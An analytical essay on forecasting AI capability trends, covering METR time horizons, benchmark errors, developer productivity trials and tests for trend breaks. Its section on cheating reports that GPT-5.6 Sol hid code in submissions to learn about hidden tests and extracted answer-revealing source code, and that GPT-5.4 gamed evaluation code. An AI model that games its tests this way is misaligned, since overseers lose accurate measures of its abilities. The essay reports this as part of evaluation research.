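Measurement choices could therefore account for more than half of the gap, but probably not all of it. It would be a mistake to pick the last row just because it closes most of the gap. Some choices also have the opposite effect. METR estimates a task's length from the people who completed it and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

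Most of these changes affect only the latest points or shift the whole line up or down. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Of these changes, only the new task suite clearly changed the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and correcting them would change the slope.

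Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the log scale are equally hard for AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

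This is a reason to be careful with growth rates fitted to models from 2023 and 2024, because many of those models were in the flat stretch. It doesn't explain the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, since both already had horizons above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Models beyond the longest tasks

A test can't measure how capable a model is if the model passes nearly everything in it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

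A lower bound is enough to refute some forecasts. Extending the 207-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 4.3 hours for 8 May 2026, the day METR added Mythos Preview. If the lower bound of 16 hours is right, the model was at least 1.9 doublings above that trend. The 89-day trend gives about 30 hours for the same date, and the suite has too few long tasks to show whether Mythos Preview was above or below it. For the same reason, the suite can't be used to test the forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Plotting Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours could show a slowdown caused by the lack of long tasks.

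METR has since extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its newer evaluations of public models on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

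Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure longer horizons, but it also changes the suite again. Comparing a horizon from before November with one from after it raises the same problem as in January. The problem may be bigger this time, because open-ended tasks may require different skills as well as more time.

### Cheating and test set-ups

The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

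| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, more than twice the gap for Opus 4.6. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The standard rule also has a problem, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

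METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on its other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to make a safety judgement under uncertainty. But a forecaster can't then use Sol to test the trend, because METR relied partly on the trend to decide which results were plausible.

Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports that an earlier OpenAI model had the same problem as Sol. Its horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes, a difference of 1.2 doublings. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find suspicious runs, but any cheating they miss counts as success and lengthens the measured horizon.

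Sometimes the gap comes from the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, where they have to work out what to do. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with a set-up that included features OpenAI designed for managing the information available to the model.

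A forecast of 80% would have been about 17 points too high judged by the 62.7% score and 20 points too low judged by the higher one. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so that is the score to compare with those of other developers' models. The higher score is still some evidence of what Astra can do with suitable software. Forecasters need to specify which score they are predicting.

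### Faulty and leaked questions

Errors in a benchmark can hide progress. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so improvement on that problem doesn't raise the score. Epoch AI published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43.

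OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, found errors of both kinds, some that raised scores and some that lowered them. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, and progress would seem to stall near that level.

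The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores without any improvement in general programming ability. The two kinds of error may have partly cancelled out, so a score close to the forecast isn't strong evidence that the forecast was right.

OpenAI audited problems that models fail, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but tends to miss tests that accept wrong solutions. A random sample would have given a better estimate of the net effect of these two kinds of flaw.

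### Developers who expected AI to make them faster

Even an accurate benchmark can lead to a bad forecast about ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took. When they used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

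The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Economics experts forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts forecast 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR examined about 20 possible causes and sorted them by the evidence for each. It found five that probably contributed:

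- the developers were too optimistic about how useful AI would be
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI's suggestions were often unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of them
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The evidence was mixed or unclear for a second group, which included the possibility that taking part in an experiment made people use AI more than they normally would. METR found evidence against a third group, which included several ways the experiment itself could have produced the result. The developers used leading models, mostly followed the instructions about when to use AI, and did not abandon more of the difficult tasks in one condition than in the other. The slowdown also persisted when METR changed its statistical method.

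METR looked for evidence beyond the slowdown itself, as the first of the five questions for a new factor requires, which is better than just naming the most plausible cause. For instance, if familiarity with the code matters, AI should slow developers down more on the tasks they know best, and METR found that it did. We can't tell from the trial how much of the 19% slowdown each cause explains.

METR's time-horizon benchmark measures whether a model can complete a self-contained task well enough to pass an automatic test, while the trial measured how quickly a person who already knows a large project can produce work that meets its standards. The trial's result therefore doesn't show that the benchmark was wrong. In separate work, METR has found that AI systems do substantially worse when it judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

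### The follow-up that lost its best cases

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

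METR considers the apparent reversal in these results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI reduces three of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other seven. Over all ten tasks, it saves 24% of the time. If the developer holds back the three tasks on which AI helps, the trial will find a saving of zero, even though METR randomised the remaining tasks correctly.

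The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also didn't finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence for the size of the change.

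Data from inside AI companies avoid some of these difficulties and show another large gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is fast progress, but a benchmark horizon of 12 hours or more would suggest a higher success rate. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

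Part of this difference was predictable, because METR's outside contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. Dividing OpenAI's factor of 33 by that range leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 7 for messier tasks and other causes. Naam also argues that the gap is growing. But his benchmark figures are extrapolated from models' ECI scores, because METR's suite could no longer measure the best models directly, so some of the growth might be extrapolation error.

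### When it is fair to blame the measure

Someone who blames the measurement needs evidence of the fault other than the missed forecast itself, as with the damaged mirror at Sobral. They should also apply the same correction to every model they compare, and have good reason to think they would have made it if the result had gone the other way.

METR's March correction meets this standard. Anyone could have found the fault by comparing the code with the intended method. METR also recalculated the other models' results, and the correction lowered its most striking recent results. The January change of task suite nearly meets the standard. METR revised tasks because of specific defects, but it couldn't apply the new suite to the oldest models, so the doubling time since 2023 is a better test of the suite's effect than the doubling time since 2019.

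A forecaster defending the 207-day trend would not be justified in replacing Opus 4.6's 12 hours with the 7 hours 11 minutes from private tasks, because there is no independent evidence that the public tasks gave the model an unfair advantage. The lower figure makes the gap more uncertain, but it would be a correction only if someone found that the model had seen the answers.

The best protection is to decide how to score cheating before seeing the results. METR was already counting cheating as failure when it tested Sol. A forecaster who had predicted 200 hours and decided afterwards that exploits should count as successes would have a much weaker case, even though it can be reasonable to want to know what a model can achieve by any means.

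METR's explanation of the second developer trial also passes, because the evidence of selection comes from refusals and surveys, which METR would have had whatever the trial found. Even if the trial had measured a 50% saving, the missing developers and tasks would have been a reason to think it too low. This evidence shows the direction of the bias but not its size, so METR would need a trial that keeps those developers and tasks to find out whether forecasts of a large speed-up were right. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

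## Telling a change of trend from noise

Claude Opus 4.6 was between 0.7 and 1.9 doublings above the forecast from the 207-day trend, depending on how analysts treat METR's data. Progress might have sped up, or one strong model might have landed above an unchanged trend. To choose between these explanations, a forecaster needs the whole series of models and a rule for how much better a bent line must fit than a straight one.

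### How much better must a bent line fit?

A least-squares trend line is the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. That sum is called the residual sum of squares, or RSS. On a chart of time horizons, the distances are measured in doublings, so a model one doubling off the line adds 1 to the RSS and a model two doublings off adds 4.

A line that bends at date τ has the form

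log₂ h = a + b · t + d · max(0, t − τ)

The bent line has slope b before τ and b + d afterwards. Setting d to zero gives the straight line, so the bent line can never fit worse than the straight one. With real data it nearly always fits a little better, even if the trend never changed.

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. In its general form, which Stata's *estat sbknown* sets out, every coefficient may change at the break, so the level can jump as well as the slope. The analyst fits one line to all n points, then separate lines to the points before and after the date, and calculates

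F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors for the single line, and RSS₂ is the sum for the two lines together. If the trend didn't change and the errors are independent, F exceeds a known threshold only 5% of the time. For 20 models the threshold is 3.63, which F reaches when using two lines reduces the squared error by 31%.

This threshold is valid only if the break date was chosen without looking at the data. A forecaster who sees a bend in a chart at spring 2024 and then runs Chow's test for that date has in effect tried every date and kept the best. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) describes the usual remedy, which is to calculate F for every candidate date and compare the largest value with a stricter threshold. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated these stricter thresholds in 1993. According to Stata's *estat sbsingle*, he also advised excluding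 the first and last 15% of the series from the candidate dates, because too few points lie beyond those dates to fit a separate trend. With 20 models, the test therefore can't look for a break among the latest three.

Analysts of AI trends often use the Bayesian information criterion instead:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here k is the number of fitted values, and the line with the lower BIC is preferred. A straight line has two fitted values (a and b), and a bent line has four (a, b, d and τ). The bent line therefore has the lower BIC if n ln(RSS_line / RSS_bent) is more than 2 ln n. For 20 points, 2 ln n is 5.99, so the bent line's RSS must be less than e^(−5.99/20) = 0.74 times the straight line's, a reduction of 26%. For the 11 frontier models in METR's January table, the required reduction is 35%.

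The table compares the thresholds for 20 points.

| Rule | Reduction needed if only the slope changes | Reduction needed if level and slope change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test, date fixed in advance | 21% | 31% |
| BIC, date found by searching | 26% | 36% |
| 5% test with Andrews's threshold, date found by searching | 34% | 42% |

BIC is more lenient than Andrews's thresholds because it counts the break date as one ordinary fitted value, although searching through dates gives an analyst more freedom to fit the data than one such value would. Andrews's thresholds are only a rough guide here, because he derived them for long series and for explanatory variables that don't rise steadily the way the date does.

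Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention bootstrapping as an alternative. An analyst could simulate thousands of series with a straight trend and realistic scatter, find the best-fitting break in each, and count how often it improves the fit at least as much as the break in the real data. The notes also warn that errors that depend on one another need a correction. Data on AI models are likely to have such errors because developers reuse methods from one model in the next, and a run of high points can then look like a break in the trend.

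### The bend in METR's series

METR's doubling time depends heavily on which models an analyst includes. METR gave these figures in January 2026, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| First year included | Old task suite | New task suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A trend that speeds up would produce this pattern. But the models from 2024 onward appear in all three rows, so the rows are not independent measurements. The rows also don't show what kind of acceleration took place, because a single bend and a smooth upward curve would both shorten the doubling time for later starting years.

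METR had already raised the possibility of a faster trend in its first report, in March 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, calls that estimate "pretty speculative" because it rested on only six data points. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose six models are evenly spaced over a year, and their measured horizons typically differ from the trend by half a doubling. The standard error of the fitted rate is then about 0.6 doublings a year. If the fitted rate is three doublings a year, its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7, which includes the old rate of 1.8. With twelve models over two years, the interval narrows to between 2.5 and 3.5 and excludes the old rate.

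The January 2026 figures only partly confirm the faster trend, though the post treats them as confirmation. Models that METR measured after its first report, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept up the faster pace on the old suite and are included in its figure of 109 days. The fall from 109 to 89 days came from the new test, so it doesn't confirm the trend. Later models have hardly changed the longer-run figures, which the writer Dror Poleg, using a results file with 26 models, gives as about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

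Another LessWrong analysis compared a straight line with a bent one on METR's frontier models, and the bent line had the better BIC. The analyst then removed a random fifth of the models, searched for the best break date again, and repeated this a few thousand times. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. But the middle 90% ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024, a range of 16 months.

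The date of the break is uncertain partly because there is little data around it. METR's older list of frontier models includes none released between a GPT-4 update on 6 November 2023 and GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so a break date within those six months depends on where the two fitted lines cross. Estimating the uncertainty by removing models at random understates it, because any two of the reduced series still share most of their models. The date is therefore too uncertain to identify a cause by timing alone.

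The bend could also be an artefact of the time scale, because frontier models in 2024 were passing through the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. Their statistical model also estimates each AI system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from METR's shared-slope method, so the easy stretch is unlikely to have created the bend in that series.

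### Epoch's test of eight curves

A bent line can fit old data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore compared curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
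- an index based on WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, the second was two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and the third was a line that could bend once if that improved the BIC. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time: a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Time horizons were on a log scale, so an exponential curve there means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

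The test used an expanding window. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off (January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI) and measured how far the curve's predictions were from all the results of the next six months. It then repeated the process, adding one observation each time, until the data ran out. An overfitted curve should do badly on this test.

Epoch decided beforehand to use six months as its main forecasting distance, though it also calculated errors for the next point alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months. It prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, which helps stop busy release periods from dominating the result. Four measures, four versions and five distances make 80 possible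 comparisons, so choosing the main distance beforehand left Epoch less room to pick a flattering one. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on the three measures other than WeirdML. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures. To identify close contenders, Epoch repeated the ranking with individual observations or blocks of data removed, and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials. Too many curves remained for Epoch to determine a precise growth rate.

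A straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, this is only weak evidence against acceleration, because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

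Epoch kept later data out of each fit, but it chose the eight curves knowing how the whole period turned out. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, so nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models that June. In Hitchcock and Sober's terms, Epoch predicted the numbers but accommodated the shape of the curve. Successive windows also share most of their data, so the test is less demanding than the number of windows suggests.

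The three measures are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and found that a model's score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon makes a fault in one benchmark a less likely explanation for the acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a lucky run of strong models, which would raise both measures.

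### How soon would a new acceleration be visible?

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated AI models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled, while new benchmarks became harder at a steady pace. They then generated benchmark scores from the simulation and used only those scores as input to the method. The method estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

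With a moderate amount of noise, the acceleration was detected within two to three months. Raising the noise from half this level to four times this level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a false-alarm rate of 38% means that a detection multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who started at even odds should end up no more than 72% confident.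 Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, which Ho and colleagues report as a 1.95-fold acceleration. They had set the threshold at 2, so by their own rule this was not a detection, but it missed narrowly and the threshold is a matter of choice. The result would be weak evidence by itself, but Epoch's prediction tests and the similar break date in METR's series make a real change in 2024 considerably more likely.

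### Has growth already begun to level off?

The same data can also suggest a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

The horizon h rises towards a ceiling γ. Growth in minutes per month is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half of γ, and slows after that. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date.

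The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but this comparison is strongly biased towards the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to errors in minutes, while METR fits errors on a log scale. When errors are measured in minutes, the latest models dominate the fit. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, whereas missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by half adds only 7. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues calculated all the errors on the data they used for fitting. They acknowledge these limits and present the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

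Later models provide a better test. On METR's old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must have been near these values at its inflection in June, which implies a ceiling of about three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR measured its horizon on the same suite at 4.8 hours, which is above that ceiling. The interval for that measurement, 1.8 to 21 hours, is too wide for this result alone to refute the curve.

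The sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025 has failed as a forecast. Opus 4.6 later reached a horizon of 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR measured both on its new suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase of any model in its comparison. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55% to allow for the change of suite still leaves it below six hours. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to about that level only under the harshest treatment of its data, with private tasks and a correction for errors in human times.

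METR gives a general reason not to trust fitted S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a language model's basic ability and reasoning ability follow separate sigmoids that are multiplied together. It puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning ability in June 2026. Growth looks exponential only as long as new techniques arrive to replace those that are levelling off.

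They prove a simplified version of this for a product of several staggered sigmoids. There, the growth rate on a log scale can only fall, because each sigmoid contributes less as it levels off. The simplified version therefore can't explain why METR's doubling time shortened in 2024. The fitted version can, because reasoning ability starts to count only when developers introduce it.

The fit of Ge and colleagues' two-part sigmoid model to past data is not much help in judging it. The model had an error of 204, while an exponential version of it had an error of 2,875. But METR's simple exponential, which is a special case of that exponential version, had an error of only 340. The error of 2,875 must therefore come mostly from how Ge and colleagues fitted the exponential version, not from the shape of the curve.

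The two-part model stays close to METR's older exponential trend until about July 2026 and predicts a plateau afterwards. Opus 4.6 was well above both curves in February. METR's suite can't test for the plateau, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, but the ECI gives some indication. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the best ECI score at that model's release as 157 and the current best as 173. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, a 16-point rise would have taken more than a year. A plateau may still come, but the ECI has risen faster than the prediction of a nearby plateau would suggest.

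Other analysts have also found that the same past data can fit very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, fitted four paths of AI ability over time to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). One path was a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, curved upward, and the last levelled off. All four predicted results on tasks left out of the fit almost equally well.

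The four paths give very different forecasts. The one that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one working month, whereas the other three will reach it if they continue long enough. A METR researcher objected that the post had left out the earliest models and that some of the curves would fit them poorly. The analyst added those models and found that the four paths still fitted about equally well, although a visible kink in the data was hard to fit with any single smooth curve. The post did not test a line with a break.

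### Forecasting Opus 4.6 with the 89-day rate

METR published the 89-day doubling time on 29 January 2026, a week before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The estimate did not include Opus 4.6, so the model can serve as an out-of-sample test. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that rate gives the 15-hour forecast, about 0.3 of a doubling above METR's corrected measurement of 12 hours.

The result depends on the starting model. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and came out only 73 days before Opus 4.6:

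| Doubling time | Forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast from Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15.0 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 131 days | 6.3 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 196 days | 3.4 hours | 6.9 hours |

The 89-day rate comes closest to 12 hours from both starting points, but it is too high from one and too low from the other. Starting from Opus 4.5 gives a weak test of growth rates because, over 73 days, the slowest and fastest rates produce forecasts less than half a doubling apart. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows more time for the forecasts to diverge, but METR had used the models released in between to estimate the rates. Anyone making this calculation now can also choose the starting model after seeing the answer. A forecaster could have avoided that last problem by writing down a starting point on 29 January.

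METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was even closer to the forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026) reported the estimate on 20 February as 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR corrected it down to 12 hours in March, so the near-perfect agreement was partly luck.

The interval also limits what we can conclude from this one model. It excludes the forecast of 3.4 hours but includes all the others in the table. The Opus 4.6 result is therefore evidence against horizons having kept to a 196-day doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't distinguish an 89-day doubling time from a 131-day one. It also can't distinguish a steady fast trend from one that is still speeding up, because that requires checking whether the slope changes over several models.

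Results from more models would normally settle whether the trend had changed, but METR's tasks soon became too short to measure them. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the 89-day trend passes the suite's 16-hour limit in mid-March 2026, the 131-day trend around the beginning of April, and the 196-day trend at the end of April. Even on the slowest trend, that left less than three months to test the new rate.

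## Testing rival causes of the 2024 acceleration

Several changes in how developers build and test AI models could have sped up progress from 2024. Nobody can rerun that year with one of the changes removed, so analysts have to compare what each cause implies about when progress sped up, on which tasks, in which models and for how long.

### The proposed causes

The most common explanation is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Developers apply RL after pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. RL on problems whose answers a computer can check produced reasoning models, beginning with o1-preview in September 2024. Epoch AI notes in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

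In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord puts more weight on inference compute, the computation a model uses when answering. Reasoning models write much longer outputs, and Ord argues that most of their advantage comes from this extra computation and that RL matters mainly because it teaches them to use it.

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, is sceptical of the RL explanation in *Straight lines on graphs*. He suspects that the tasks that most affect METR's time horizons have become more like the tasks developers train on, because both must be easy to check automatically. On this view the measured progress is real but covers a shrinking share of what people might want AI to do. He also suspects that METR's harder tasks favour AI systems, and that luck played a part, because there are only about 20 effective data points.

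Commenters on LessWrong have suggested that better training data caused the acceleration. Developers may have started filtering their text more carefully and including more code around 2023, which would have improved the models they released in 2024.

AI tools that speed up AI research are a poor candidate for 2024, because models that could help much with research came later.

| Cause | When growth speeds up | Tasks affected | Models affected | How long it lasts |
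|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL and reasoning models | September 2024, or earlier if developers used RL without announcing it | Mostly those a computer can check | Those trained with much RL | Until RL takes up a large share of training computation |
| More inference compute | September 2024 | Those where longer reasoning helps | Those that write long outputs | Until the cost approaches that of human labour |
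| Test tasks more like training tasks | Gradually | Those that resemble training tasks | Those trained on similar tasks | As long as developers keep choosing such tasks |
| Better training data | Gradually, perhaps from early 2024 | Many, especially where the data improved most | Reasoning and non-reasoning models | Until the improvements run out |
| Chance | No particular date | No pattern | No pattern | Later models fall back towards the old trend |
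| **Observed** | Fitted breaks between April and October 2024 | Clear in mathematics and programming, absent on WeirdML | A step up for reasoning models, and perhaps faster growth in others | No lasting slowdown on the ECI so far |

### Why a change in September can look like one in spring

The timing of the acceleration seems to be evidence against reasoning models as its cause. Epoch's break date for the ECI and the LessWrong analysis's median break date for METR's series are both in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Several models without long reasoning came out between April and September, and they lie on the faster part of the fitted line. However, Epoch's fit to METR's data puts the break in October 2024, the month after o1-preview, with an acceleration of 40%.

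Some of this conflict may come from the shape of the fitted curve. A line with one bend can't jump, so if reasoning models started at a higher level, the line has to steepen before they appear in order to reach them.

Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, which uses ECI data from 1 September 2026, allows an estimate of the size of this effect. Epoch fitted one line to the 10 non-reasoning models that set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the 13 reasoning models that did so. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 ECI points a year and the reasoning line by 14.

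On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. Their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year before rounding, so the lines meet 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024, if extended backwards. A single bent line would tend to bend well before September even if nothing changed until then. The early break date is therefore much weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause than it first appears.

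### Did non-reasoning models speed up as well?

Epoch's table also contains evidence that something changed before reasoning models arrived. The best non-reasoning score rose 11 points in a year, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. That rate is nearly double the slope of the line fitted to the whole non-reasoning series.

The record score hardly rose in the year before Claude 3 Opus, because GPT-4 had already scored 126.2 in March 2023. But that score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and Epoch gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only 121.9. Measured from the June version, growth up to Claude 3 Opus was about 6 points a year. The apparent standstill in 2023 may therefore come from an overestimate of the March score.

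The later growth is uncertain too. If Claude 3 Opus is at the top of its interval and GPT-4.5 is at the bottom of its own, the rise is only 6 points. Even so, non-reasoning models most likely improved faster in 2024 than in 2023, which long reasoning can't explain directly. Better data could explain it, as could test tasks that had become more like training tasks.

Some separate evidence suggests that data can have an effect of this size. Microsoft trains its small Phi models on heavily filtered and machine-written text. In April 2024 it released phi-3-small, with 7.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. Epoch scores them at 121.6 and 116.3, respectively. The uncertainty intervals overlap, and the models differ in more than their data. The comparison also doesn't show that the developers of the largest models improved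 their data at the right time to explain the acceleration.

### Did RL begin earlier, unannounced?

Supporters of the RL explanation also reply that developers may have trained models with RL on checkable tasks before September 2024 without saying so, and without producing the long reasoning that made o1 recognisable. Their main evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time and nearly matched o1 at it.

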